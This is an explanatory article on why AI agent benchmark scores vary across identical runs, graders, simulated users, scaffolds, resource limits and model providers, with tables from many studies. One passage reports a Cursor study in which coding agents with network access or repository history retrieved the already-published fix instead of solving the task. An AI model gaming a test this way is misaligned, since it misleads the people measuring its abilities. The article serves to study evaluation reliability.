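In two trials at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B was asked to let Python code loop directly over Django's Paginator class, which splits long lists into pages. It produced the same 93 tokens of reasoning in both trials, then wrote "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. In the first trial, it searched a single file whose location it had guessed, and later inserted the new code in the wrong place and broke the file. In the second, it searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task. This does not prove that the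 wording decided the outcome, since many later choices could also have differed. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to vary more because such differences build on each other, but they did not test this. Both of their scaffolds kept the full conversation history, whereas many commercial agents summarise it as they go, which could add variation.

### Why temperature 0 is not deterministic

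A language model gives every possible next token a score, and at temperature 0 the software picks the token with the highest score. If the scores were identical on every run, the text would be too.

Repeating the same test without changes can give different results because servers process requests from several users together in a batch. The size of the batch changes with the load and affects how the processor splits up long sums, and therefore the order in which it adds the numbers. The order matters because computers round after each step. In an example from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 disappears in the rounding, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

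In a language model, these differences are usually tiny, and they have no effect when one token is much more likely than the others. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model outputs. That token becomes part of the input for everything that follows, so the agent may run a different command, read a different file and write a different fix.

In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab argued that a model's answers to the same prompt vary mainly because the load on the server varies, which affects ordinary processors as well as graphics chips (quoted in Willison, 2025). They found that a model's calculations usually contain no step that depends on the order in which parallel processors finish their work, though this unpredictable order had been a common explanation. Scores also varied when Bjarnason and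 colleagues ran Qwen3-32B and DeepSWE-preview on their own hardware, so renting a private machine is not enough to avoid the problem.

Rewriting the model's basic calculations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size fixes this, but makes the model slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% in SGLang, a program for running language models on servers, compared with 61.5% in Thinking Machines Lab's post. SGLang also accepts a random seed with each request, so the same random choices recur even above temperature 0. A tester can then repeat a trial exactly without the loss of accuracy that DeepSWE-preview suffered at temperature 0.

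Deterministic inference controls only the model. Mustahsan and colleagues list other sources of variation, including slow responses, rate limits, unstable outside services and the rules for retries and timeouts. In their experiments, a trial that exceeded 120 seconds counted as wrong, so a slow server could turn a success into a failure even if the model chose the same tokens. A timeout message or an altered web page also enters the model's input and can change what the agent does next. Testers who use a commercial model through its provider also cannot change how the provider's servers do the calculations.

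### When graders and simulated users vary too

LiveMCPBench tests agents on a large collection of tools accessed through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) ran the benchmark's 95 tasks 23 times with one model, MiniMax-M2.7. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

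In this experiment, the grader varied along with the agent. For every trial, a language model first listed the key points that a good solution should cover and then judged the transcript against its list, so the same behaviour could be judged against a strict list in one run and a lenient one in the next. The 23 scores combine both sources of variation, and Vaghasiya and colleagues note that separating them would require grading the same saved transcripts repeatedly.

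Much of the difference between the spread of 18.9 points and the 2.2 to 6.0 points on SWE-bench Verified comes from the size of the experiments. Chance averages out less over 95 tasks than over 500, and the highest and lowest scores tend to be further apart in 23 runs than in ten. With 500 similar tasks and ten runs, the same variation per task would give a spread of about 7 points.

The observed standard deviation of 5.4 points is still suspiciously high. If the trials were independent, it would be at most 4.7 points by the binomial formula, and about 3.3 points if differences between tasks made up half of the variance, as they usually do. The excess suggests that something affected many trials in the same run, perhaps a slow service or a change at the model's provider, but 23 runs are too few to be conclusive.

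Mustahsan and colleagues also used a language model as the judge, both in the GAIA experiment described earlier and in a second one with 50 questions from FRAMES, which requires agents to find and combine facts from several documents. On FRAMES, the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variance due to differences between questions, ranged from 0.50 to 0.74 across eight model setups. The lowest value belonged to GPT-5 with web search, which was also the most accurate at 77.3%. On GAIA, the ICC was higher for GPT-5 than for GPT-4o at all three difficulty levels:

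| GAIA level | GPT-4o with search | GPT-5 with search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| 3 (hardest) | 0.30 | 0.63 |

They interpret the increase at level 3 as a sign that GPT-5 behaves more consistently. However, their figures imply a within-task variance of about 0.094 for GPT-5 and only 0.044 for GPT-4o. On the 26 questions at that level, GPT-5's score would have a standard deviation of about 6 points from run to run, compared with 4 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's ICC is low mainly because it failed almost every question, so its results varied little from one question to another.

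### Twenty repetitions of 507 business workflows

Microsoft's ThinkingBox uses a varying simulated user and a mostly fixed grader. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 507 workflows, such as changing a hotel booking, updating an insurance policy or giving an employee access to software. Each model attempted each workflow 20 times.

In one task described in Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, a guest wants a quiet room, the booking has no special requests, and a support ticket is open. To pass, the agent must add the request to the booking, close the ticket with the right resolution and tell the guest that the room is subject to availability. Every trial starts new copies of the tools with the same initial records, so nothing left over from one trial can affect another.

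A program compares the final records with the expected ones. Only 30 tasks, including this one, also use a language model to check the agent's last message. Another language model, GPT-5.4-mini, simulates the customer and words its answers differently from trial to trial, so the results describe how an agent handles a range of similar conversations.

| Model | Average success | Tasks never solved | Tasks sometimes solved | Tasks solved 20 times out of 20 |
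|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 106 | 160 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 45 | 334 | 128 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 147 | 129 | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 31 | 408 | 68 |

The average scores of GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 differ by less than a point, but their results across repeated attempts are very different. Kimi-K3 solved all but 31 tasks at least once, but the number of tasks solved on every attempt was more than three times as high for GPT-6 Astra.

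Requiring twenty successes in twenty runs is a strict standard. An agent with a 97% chance of solving a task in each run has only a 54% chance of solving it in all twenty, and Li and colleagues count system errors as failures. The task counts are a better guide than the paper's pass^20 figures, which seem to mix two estimators. The paper lists GPT-5.4 at 30.6%, although 128 of 507 tasks is 25.2%.

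Developers need fewer runs to compare versions of an agent when its scores are consistent. The published averages and standard errors imply that single-run scores have a standard deviation of just under 1 point for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, 1.4 for GPT-5.4 and 1.6 for Kimi-K3. To detect a two-point improvement, a developer would need about three or four runs per version for an agent as consistent as Claude Opus 5 and about ten for one like Kimi-K3.

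The simulated customer may cause some failures. Li and colleagues had two language models check 19,390 of its replies, and the models flagged 6.3% for contradictions or for unsupported claims that could affect the task. Human reviewers checked a sample of the flags and agreed with only about half, so the true rate is probably lower. The share of replies flagged ranged from 0.4% in conversations with Qwen3.6-27B to 23.9% in those with GPT-5.2, so the customer may be less reliable for some agents than for others.

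Repeating a test this many times can also expose a change that nobody intended to measure. Microsoft earlier reported an average of 37.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, but Li and colleagues reported 32.1%, both for 20 trials of the same number of tasks. If the trials are independent, the standard error of this difference is at most 0.7 points, so ordinary variation in the agent's behaviour cannot explain the 5.8-point drop. Something else must have differed, such as the model's deployment, the test's code or the number of system errors.

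### Whether newer agents are more consistent

A team at Princeton studied how consistency has changed over time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on the 165 GAIA tasks and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They ran each task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it, and calculated outcome consistency as

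$$\frac{(2p_1-1)^2+(2p_2-1)^2+\cdots+(2p_N-1)^2}{N},$$

where N is the number of tasks and pᵢ is the share of the five runs in which the agent solved task i. A task that the agent always or never solves scores 1, a task it solves four times out of five scores 0.36, and one it solves three times out of five scores 0.04. An agent that fails everything is therefore perfectly consistent, because the measure is meant to be separate from accuracy.

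Since (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of passing a task, outcome consistency is 1 minus four times the within-task variance. With only five runs, the estimate tends to be too high. For example, an agent with an even chance of passing every task should score 0 but would average 0.2. An earlier preprint misstated the formula, and the correct version is in the paper published at the ICML conference.

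Outcome consistency was low for all the models. Rabanser and colleagues also found that agents tended to take similar kinds of action in repeated trials, but in a different order. The amount of computation varied a lot too, especially on GAIA.

The researchers then varied the test conditions and scored each agent by dividing its accuracy under the new conditions by its normal accuracy, with a maximum score of 1. To vary the wording, they used five paraphrases of each task written by GPT-4o. To simulate faulty tools, they injected errors such as failed logins and failed tool calls with a probability of 20%. They also changed the names and data formats that the tools used. Most models scored close to 1 with faulty tools and altered formats. Paraphrases lowered scores more, and some models handled them much better than others.

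An overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness to these changes, and how well the agent's stated confidence predicted its success. It rose only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy improved much more. The score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can approach a task in more ways.

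Part of this lag may come from how the score is built, because two of the three robustness measures were already near their maximum. That does not apply to outcome consistency, which stayed low. The study used only one scaffold for each benchmark and only 26 airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues also acknowledge that temperature 0 may misrepresent models that work best at a higher setting, such as DeepSWE-preview.

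The *Key Findings* on the project's online tracker, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, give the same conclusions for the same 24 months. The newest models in the published study, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are older than the best ones in ThinkingBox, where the pattern looks different. By the Princeton formula, GPT-6 Astra's outcome consistency on ThinkingBox would be about 0.86, compared with 0.6 for the earlier GPT-5.6-sol, although Astra's average success was lower (58.3% against 61.9%). This comparison covers only one benchmark and two models, but it suggests that the finding that consistency is improving slowly may already be out of date.

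### Removing the variation or measuring it

Removing variation helps most with debugging. If a developer edits a tool's description and a task then fails, they want to know whether the edit caused the failure. When the old version produces the same transcript every time, the first difference in the new transcript must come from the edit.

Fixing the random seed makes a run repeatable, but it helps much less with comparing the scores of two versions. Even an extra space in a prompt changes the model's input, and the agent may then take a new path on every task. The two scores can therefore still differ by luck, about as much as they would between two runs without a fixed seed. Repeating a version with the same seed will only return the same lucky or unlucky score.

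A reason to measure variation is that users will encounter it, because their requests differ in wording and the load on shared servers changes throughout the day. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful to a programmer who reviews its work, but unacceptable if it acts alone. They recommend that organisations set minimum levels of consistency before deploying an agent. Variation can also be useful, since retrying a task would not help if every attempt were the same.

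A tester who controls the model's server can run 20 trials with 20 different seeds to measure how often the agent succeeds, then replay a failed trial exactly to find out why it failed. Exact replay works only if the environment and any simulated user are repeatable too.

### Errors that repeat in every run

Some tests, like the scikit-learn task described earlier, contain a grading mistake that is the same in every run, so repeating them cannot reveal the mistake and only makes the wrong score look more certain. In one τ²-bench task, a customer cancels two flight reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent correctly answered $708, the sum of $402 and $306, but the grader required the text "1628", a total that includes the cancelled flights. Vaghasiya and colleagues had experts review 496 graded trials from four benchmarks, and the experts disagreed with the grader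 on 92 of them.

The Princeton study shows that measuring consistency does little to reveal mistakes in the tasks. It used 26 airline tasks, left from an original 50 after other researchers found errors in 24. Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy was clearly higher on the 26 tasks than on all 50, but consistency did not reliably improve. Repeating a test also would not show that a model had seen the solutions during training.

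Repeated runs of several agents can still help narrow down why an agent fails a task. If an agent fails a task 20 times out of 20, the task may be too hard for it, or the grader may be rejecting good answers. GPT-6 Astra failed every run on 147 of the ThinkingBox tasks, while Kimi-K3 did so on only 31. Kimi-K3 therefore passed at least 116 of those 147 tasks at least once, so a grader that rejects every answer cannot explain GPT-6 Astra's failures on most of them.

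## Experiments that change one part of the test setup

Once testers know how much a score varies between identical runs, they can change one part of the configuration and see whether the score changes by more than that. Engineers at Anthropic did this with computing resources after their scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of their trials had ended in infrastructure errors, most of which had nothing to do with the model's ability. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, an engineering post from February 2026, explains the cause.

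Each Terminal-Bench task comes with a recommended amount of memory and processing power. The software that runs a container reserves a guaranteed allocation for it and kills it if it exceeds a separate hard limit. Anthropic's system set both to the recommended amount, so a momentary jump in memory use could end a trial that was going well. The service behind the official leaderboard let containers exceed the recommended amount temporarily.

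The engineers ran one Claude model with the same scaffold and tasks under six configurations, from the strict limit to no limit at all.

| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | No significant change (p = 0.40) |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

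Tripling the limit prevented most of the crashes but barely changed the score, because most of the agents that crashed were not on the way to a correct solution. Going from the tripled limit to no limit reduced errors by 1.6 points and raised the score by almost 4. Even if every trial that avoided an error had succeeded, more than half of this gain must have come from something else.

The extra memory let agents use methods that had been impossible before. In one task that involves fitting a Bayesian network, some models first install a large set of Python data-science packages. Under the strict limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent writes any code for the task. Other models write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library, which needs far less memory. Tight limits therefore favor agents that use little memory, and a comparison of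 two models could come out differently on different hardware.

The engineers varied the memory on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten trials each. The score was 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory. If results varied within tasks as much as they did for the agent that scored 34.4% on SWE-bench Verified, the standard error of this difference would be about 1.0 point. The effect is therefore less certain than the one on Terminal-Bench, although scores rose steadily with memory.

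Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both the guaranteed amount and the limit for each task, with a gap wide enough to prevent accidental crashes but too narrow to raise scores noticeably. On Terminal-Bench, a limit of three times the guaranteed amount met both conditions. The company advises treating leaderboard differences below 3 points with scepticism until testers document and match their configurations. Its engineers also noticed that scores changed with the time of day, probably because model servers respond more slowly when busy, but they did not measure this effect.

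### Scaffolds on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

A different scaffold changes the agent itself, so its effect can be much larger. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) compare models, scaffolds and benchmarks within one system. They ran 21,730 trials of 9 models on 9 benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service, which cost about $40,000. Their evaluation harness accepts any agent that can be called through a simple Python function, runs trials in parallel on hundreds of virtual machines, and records every model call and its cost.

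Most of the benchmarks had one specialised scaffold. On CORE-Bench Hard and SWE-bench Verified Mini, the researchers also ran a "generalist" scaffold that used the same prompts and tools for every benchmark. The specialised scaffold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and 11 of 12 on SWE-bench Verified Mini. If the two scaffolds were equally good and the comparisons independent, a split at least as uneven as 9 to 3 would occur about 15% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 11 to 1 less than 1% of the time. The generalist scaffold was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

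On Online Mind2Web, Claude models did better with a scaffold called BrowserUse, while OpenAI's models did better with one called SeeAct. Kapoor and colleagues also report that testing GPT-5 with SeeAct cost $171, while testing Claude Sonnet 4 with BrowserUse cost $1,577, although the two setups' accuracy differed by only two points. Both the model and the scaffold differ in that comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the saving came from SeeAct.

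The leaderboard includes a cleaner experiment on reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning a model does before it acts. Higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. Slightly more than half would turn out this way if effort made no difference, so the result suggests that extra effort often fails to improve accuracy, but not that it reduces it.

### Scaffold changes compared with unchanged reruns

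*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, September 2026) compared three models in the four scaffolds that come with τ-bench. The tool-calling scaffold uses the model provider's structured format for actions, and the few-shot scaffold adds example conversations. In the "act" scaffold, the model writes each action as text, and in "react" it also writes out its reasoning first. Each model attempted the same 15 retail tasks once in each scaffold, with the same simulated customer.

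| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 11 of 15 | 10 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Few-shot | 11 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Act | 10 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| React | 8 of 15 | 7 of 15 | 6 of 15 |

The models ranked differently under different scaffolds. GPT-4o tied for first place under the act scaffold and came last under react. But 15 tasks with one trial each are too few to show that the scaffold caused the change. When Zhang and colleagues reran Sonnet with the tool-calling scaffold and changed nothing, it solved 13 tasks instead of 11. GPT-4o's largest difference between scaffolds was four tasks, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.289).

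Liu and Han (2026) based their experiment in *What Does a Harness Buy?* on such reruns. They tested seven models in three widely used coding scaffolds: Anthropic's Claude Code, the open-source OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. All seven attempted the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and four also attempted most of the rest. On the hardest tasks, rerunning the same setup typically changed 13% of the results. Switching the scaffold also changed 13%, while switching the model changed 26%.

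One comparison shows how a single run can mislead. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set of tasks, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.024). Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

Some differences between scaffolds were too large to dismiss. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower with OpenCode than with the other two scaffolds. The model sometimes reached the length limit for a single response, and OpenCode, unlike Claude Code, did not prompt it to continue. OpenCode ended 34 trials on a cut-off response, and 33 of those trials failed. Liu and Han raised the limit and reran the 73 tasks on which any trial had reached it. Successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 trials, which is consistent with the cut-offs having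 lowered the score but is not conclusive (p = 0.076). DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, by contrast, scored 14 points higher with OpenCode than with mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks.

Other experiments found larger effects. In the ten-run experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, switching scaffolds lowered Devstral-2's score by almost 29 points and erased nearly all of its lead over DeepSWE-preview. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models in three scaffolds, with three attempts at each question, and published his predictions in advance. Changing the scaffold moved Claude Opus 4.7's score by up to 28 points on the medium-difficulty questions. He had predicted gaps of at least 10 points. He had also expected more capable models to depend less on the scaffold, but on these questions the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from a structured scaffold.

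The findings probably differ because Liu and Han compared three mature products for the same kind of work, whereas Starace compared basic designs, including a team of agents that plan, act and rate the results. Some published gaps may also come from poor integration with the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one.

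### A common scaffold or the best one for each model

Testers disagree about whether to run every model in the same scaffold or each model in the scaffold that suits it best. Epoch AI thinks a standard scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent is usually enough for comparing models, but that measuring the limits of current capability requires leading products such as Claude Code. It also warns that customising a scaffold for each model risks tuning the scaffold to the benchmark.

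A developer who wants to replace the model inside an existing agent can compare models in a common scaffold. The prompts, tools and stopping rules stay the same, so any difference beyond chance comes from the models and how well they fit that scaffold. However, a scaffold can suit one model better than another. In *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), a comparison of four models on banking conduct rules, Qwen3.8-flash-next complied most often when a reviewer was part of the scaffold (93.6% of cases) and least often when it had to search for the policy (82.1%). Each combination had 156 cases, and the uncertainty ranges of neighbouring models overlap, so the exact ranks are unreliable. Training can also make a model dependent on its scaffold. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on one scaffold lost as much as 29 points in another.

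Testing each model with its best scaffold gives a better estimate of its maximum capability than testing it with a standard one. This matters to developers who want to know what customers or attackers could achieve with a model after some engineering work. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code. Someone who saw only the first score would underestimate the model, and even the second may be too low, because a better scaffold may exist.

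Searching for the best scaffold also introduces errors. If three scaffolds are equally good and their scores have a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest score will be about 1.3 points too high on average. The tester can avoid this by measuring the chosen scaffold on held-out tasks. Unequal effort is harder to correct. If a company spends months improving the scaffold for its own model and an afternoon on a competitor's, the scores are not a fair comparison of the best each model can do.

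In *EvoX*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose a partial solution that sorts test conditions into three groups. Rules such as network access are "locked", the model and budget are "shared" within each comparison, and each scaffold keeps its own "native" prompts, tools and error recovery methods. They tested six scaffolds with six models and found that Claude Code was the best scaffold for Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's Codex was the best for GPT-6 Astra. The evidence that scaffolds work best with their own developer's model is thin. With GPT-6 Astra, Codex scored 80.2% and the researchers' own product, EvoX, scored 78.5%, a difference of about two tasks. Liu and Han found no advantage for Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 on the hardest tasks, and its lead of about 2 points on the larger set was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

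*Finding the Right Fit* (2026) covers 66 combinations of model and scaffold. It also found that the ranking of the models, the best scaffold and the advantage models have in their own vendor's scaffold changed with the setting. With a table of results for several models in several scaffolds, including reruns, readers can compare models in the same scaffold or use each model's best result to estimate its ceiling.

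### Network access and repository history

Many programming benchmarks use real bugs that developers have already fixed, so an agent with access to the internet or the project's later history may be able to find the fix. Cursor, which makes a programming tool and its own models, measured this effect in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain). The study compared the standard environment with a stricter one that removed the repository's history and blocked all network access except to approved sources of software packages.

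Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% on SWE-bench Pro in the standard environment and 73.0% in a stricter one. Cursor's Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 changed by less than a point. The environment can also change which model appears better. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, Composer 2.5 led Claude Opus 4.6 by 2.8 points in the standard environment but trailed it by 4.5 in the stricter one.

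Cursor also had a language model review Opus 4.8's transcripts from SWE-bench Pro, and it classified 63% of the successful trials as having retrieved the existing fix. Those were about 55% of all trials, but the score fell by only 14 points in the stricter environment, so Opus 4.8 could probably solve most of those tasks without looking up the answer. Jain changed the history and the network access together, so their effects cannot be separated. He notes that the size of the drop depends on the prompt.

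Strict isolation does not suit every test. A test of how well an agent uses documentation and project history should provide them, since programmers read both at work. But if the test is meant to show whether an agent can work out a repair, the agent should not have access to the finished repair.

### Preventing the environment from drifting

Environments can also change between trials or over the months between two tests. The simplest protection is to start every trial from a clean state, with new copies of the same files, databases and accounts, as in ThinkingBox. Liu and Han used a separate container for each trial. When trials share a service, one trial can affect another, as with WebArena's posting limit, described earlier.

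The copy of the software in the test environment must also match the task. One SWE-bench Multilingual task involved a 2019 bug in the program jq, but the container had a version of jq from after the fix. The agent could not reproduce the bug and concluded that someone had already fixed it.

Tasks that use the web are harder to keep stable, because pages disappear, prices change and benchmark answers appear online. On AssistantBench, a test of web research, Kapoor and colleagues identified eight cases in which an agent had found the correct answer in a published copy of the benchmark or in a paper. A list of blocked sites helps, but testers have to keep updating it. Testers can also freeze the web content by saving copies of the pages and giving every agent the same ones. This makes later tests comparable with earlier ones, but it doesn't test how the agent copes with a website whose layout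 has since changed.

Simulated services do the same for software that the agent calls. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues built a benchmark around a simulated source of trade statistics. The task number and a random seed determine all of its records, and the service can be set to return duplicates or temporary errors. Another laboratory can use the seed to recreate the same records and the correct answer, even if the real service is down. A simulated service may still lack some of the problems of the real one.

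Closing off the network can also break other parts of the test. OpenCode downloads a search program the first time it needs one, so Liu and Han had to install the program in advance. They also dropped eight of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks because grading them required a public web service.

### Different simulated users

In customer-service tests, the language model that plays the customer is part of the environment. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the customer on τ-bench's retail tasks. Averaged over three runs, the agent solved 67.0% of the tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The gap between the highest and lowest rates, 8.9 points, has a standard error of about 2.8, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, even though it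 is the largest of six possible comparisons.

*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) found a larger effect. It tested one GPT-5.5 agent on 375 tasks from the τ-bench family, with seven different models simulating the customer. Depending on the customer model, the agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% overall and from 58.8% to 88.6% on the retail tasks. The agent attempted each task only once with each customer model, but the retail gap is more than five standard errors by the binomial formula.

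A simulated customer can also change the task without changing the agent's score. The customers were instructed to wait until the agent asked for information, but one began a technical-support call by giving a name and telephone number. In successful conversations with customers who revealed too much too early, the agent made about one fewer tool call on average. The agent scored 94.7% on the telecom tasks with either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1-mini as the customer, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed all of the customer's instructions in only 47.4% of the conversations, and GPT-4.1-mini in only 73.7%. A language model made these judgements, and one of the researchers checked a small sample.

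A more obedient model would not necessarily behave like a real customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) and *Lost in Simulation* both test this by replacing the simulated customer with people while keeping the agent and grader the same. Seshadri and colleagues used 18 tasks, chosen by how often GPT-4o had solved them in five simulated conversations. GPT-4o succeeded with 30.8% of the American participants on tasks it had never solved in simulation, and with only 39.0% on tasks it had solved three times out of five. Part of the rise from zero would probably appear in a simulated rerun too, since an agent can fail five times in a row at a task it sometimes solves, but that does not explain the drop from 60% to 39.0% on the easier tasks.

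The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English but 39.4% of those with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty.

### The same model from different providers

The trained parameters of an open-weight model are public, so any company with suitable computers can offer it, and several providers may sell access to it under the same name. Epoch AI tested several such models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and changed only the provider. For every model, the average score over four runs differed between providers.

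Some of the causes had little to do with the model's ability. Providers rejected requests when they were busy, returned empty answers or cut off long ones, and Epoch AI counted the resulting errors as failures. One provider did not receive the reasoning setting through the intermediary service, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort. Request format can also affect scores. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own format and a common alternative.

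*Token Arena* (2026) compares 19 services that offered gpt-oss-120B. Their scores differed by up to 4.8 points on a combined measure and by up to 9.5 points on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. AIME has only 30 problems, so 9.5 points is about three problems. The best and worst of 19 identical services would also differ somewhat by chance.

Agents are especially sensitive to mistakes in how a provider runs a model, because a single badly formatted tool call can make a trial fail. Moonshot AI's own service for its Kimi K2 model made 1,286 tool calls in one test without a formatting error. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a programmer describes loading the published weights into vLLM, a program for running models, and finding that tool calls did not work properly. Moonshot AI also found widespread differences between its own service and those of other companies. Kimi's *Rebuilding the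 "Chain of Trust"* presents checks for whether a provider applies the required temperature, writes valid tool calls and handles very long answers, among other things.

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compares seven chatbot systems from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with the most similar models available through the companies' APIs. These models are closed, and the companies generally do not reveal which exact version produced each chatbot answer, so a difference in scores may come from the model, the chatbot's instructions or both.

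### Pinned names and withdrawn models

A provider can also change a service over time. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, developed a cheap way to detect such changes. They send the letter "x" to a model, request one token, and record the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to its most likely answers. These vary slightly from request to request, so the researchers average them over several requests on each of two dates and calculate

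$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|,$$

where n is the number of different tokens and the two averages for token i come from the first and second dates. They then mix the requests from both dates at random many times and recalculate S. If the mixed groups rarely differ as much as the real ones, something about the service has probably changed.

Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 model services every hour for more than four months and found 37 likely changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. The providers with the most changes had roughly one per service per year. The method tracks the probabilities a model assigns to possible output tokens. It can detect a single step of extra training, but it does not show whether the provider changed the model, the software or the hardware, or whether the change would affect an agent's score. It also works only with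 services that return these probabilities, about 23% of those available through the intermediary OpenRouter.

A tester pins a model by requesting a specific version, often with a date in its name, instead of a general name that the provider may later redirect to a newer model. This prevents the most obvious version change, but the tester still cannot verify that the provider is using the same weights, numerical precision, server software or hidden instructions. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replaced a model's weights without notice, and that OpenRouter could send requests for the same model name to versions with different precision. Providers can also change settings. OpenAI removed a parameter from two of its models during the leaderboard project, and several scaffolds stopped working.

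A tester can save an open-weight model's weights and serving software and control both, but the provider of a closed model can make replication impossible by withdrawing it. Seshadri and colleagues considered using Claude Sonnet 3.5, which the original τ-bench study had used, but Anthropic had retired it in October 2025. Outsiders can still re-grade saved transcripts from a withdrawn model and check the calculations, but they cannot run new trials. If the model played the customer or acted as the grader, its withdrawal affects later tests of every agent, including those built on models that are still available. A tester who hears of the retirement in time can run the old and new versions side by side to measure the difference.

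A model's successor can't simply replace it in a test, because the effect on the score can depend on the agent software running the model. DeepSeek replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and Liu and Han tested both on the 45 hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks. The replacement seems to make little difference with mini-SWE-agent, where the old model solved 22 tasks and the new one solved 21 and 20 in two runs. With OpenCode, the old model solved 19 and the new one solved 27 both times.

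## Audits of graders, task revisions and published results

A fault in the grading software usually produces an ordinary-looking score, so nobody notices it until someone recalculates the score from the saved records. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Yangze Liu (2026) did this for two public leaderboards, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and τ²-bench's own, and found errors in both without running any agents.

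### An agent that the grader skipped half the time

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard ran nine models on τ-bench's 50 airline tasks with two scaffolds: Tool-Calling, which was written for the benchmark, and the leaderboard's general-purpose Generalist. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database, the Generalist scored 13 points lower overall, and it scored lower with eight of the nine models. A reader could conclude that using a general-purpose scaffold greatly reduces accuracy.

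τ-bench grades a conversation only if the agent calls a closing tool, such as the one that transfers the customer to a human, or the simulated customer replies with a stop marker. The Generalist worked through a task in its own loop, sent the customer one closing message and exited. The simulated customer usually answered without the stop marker, and the Generalist was no longer running to continue the conversation. The benchmark therefore never checked the database, and the harness stored a zero, as it would for a failure. The grader did run if the Generalist had transferred the customer during the task.

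As a result, the grader ran on 98% of Tool-Calling's trials but only 51% of the Generalist's. The Generalist's graded trials were largely conversations it had handed over to a human, so they were not a random sample. Ignoring the ungraded trials would therefore not have fixed the score, because it would have given the Generalist an accuracy of nearly 60%, which is much too high.

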